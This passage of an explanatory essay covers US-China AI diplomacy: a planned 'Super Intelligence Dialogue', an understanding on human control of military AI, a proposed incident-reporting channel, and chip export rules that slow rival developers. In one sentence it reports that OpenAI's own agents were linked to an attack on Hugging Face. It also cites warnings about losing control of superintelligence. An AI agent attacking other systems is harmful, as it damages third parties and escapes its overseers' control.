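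The dialogue between the United States and China could in principle reach some of those outsiders. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides hoped to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

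The main result that Bessent announced afterwards was about weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or a promise to delay a launch.

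Even so, a channel for reporting incidents could help waiting teams. If a Chinese laboratory found a fault that also affected American systems, a quick warning might prevent an unsafe launch. The channel would reduce the risk only if governments used it even when the news was embarrassing. Warnings could also come late, as OpenAI took several days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

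A broader agreement seemed distant. VOA reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In the same week that Ansari called for a pause, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people would struggle to control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged AI researchers to leave the "default path", but neither his warning nor Amodei's bound anyone else.

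The American restrictions on chip sales are legally binding and affect outsiders whether or not they agree. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres as well, The Straits Times reports. These rules delay the arrival of new launchers. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it has equal computing power.

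However, the restrictions don't affect weights that people have already downloaded, and they may make it harder to agree on a pause. Bessent described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to let its developers use up the lead on a long examination. The restrictions also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, which no American export rule would cover.
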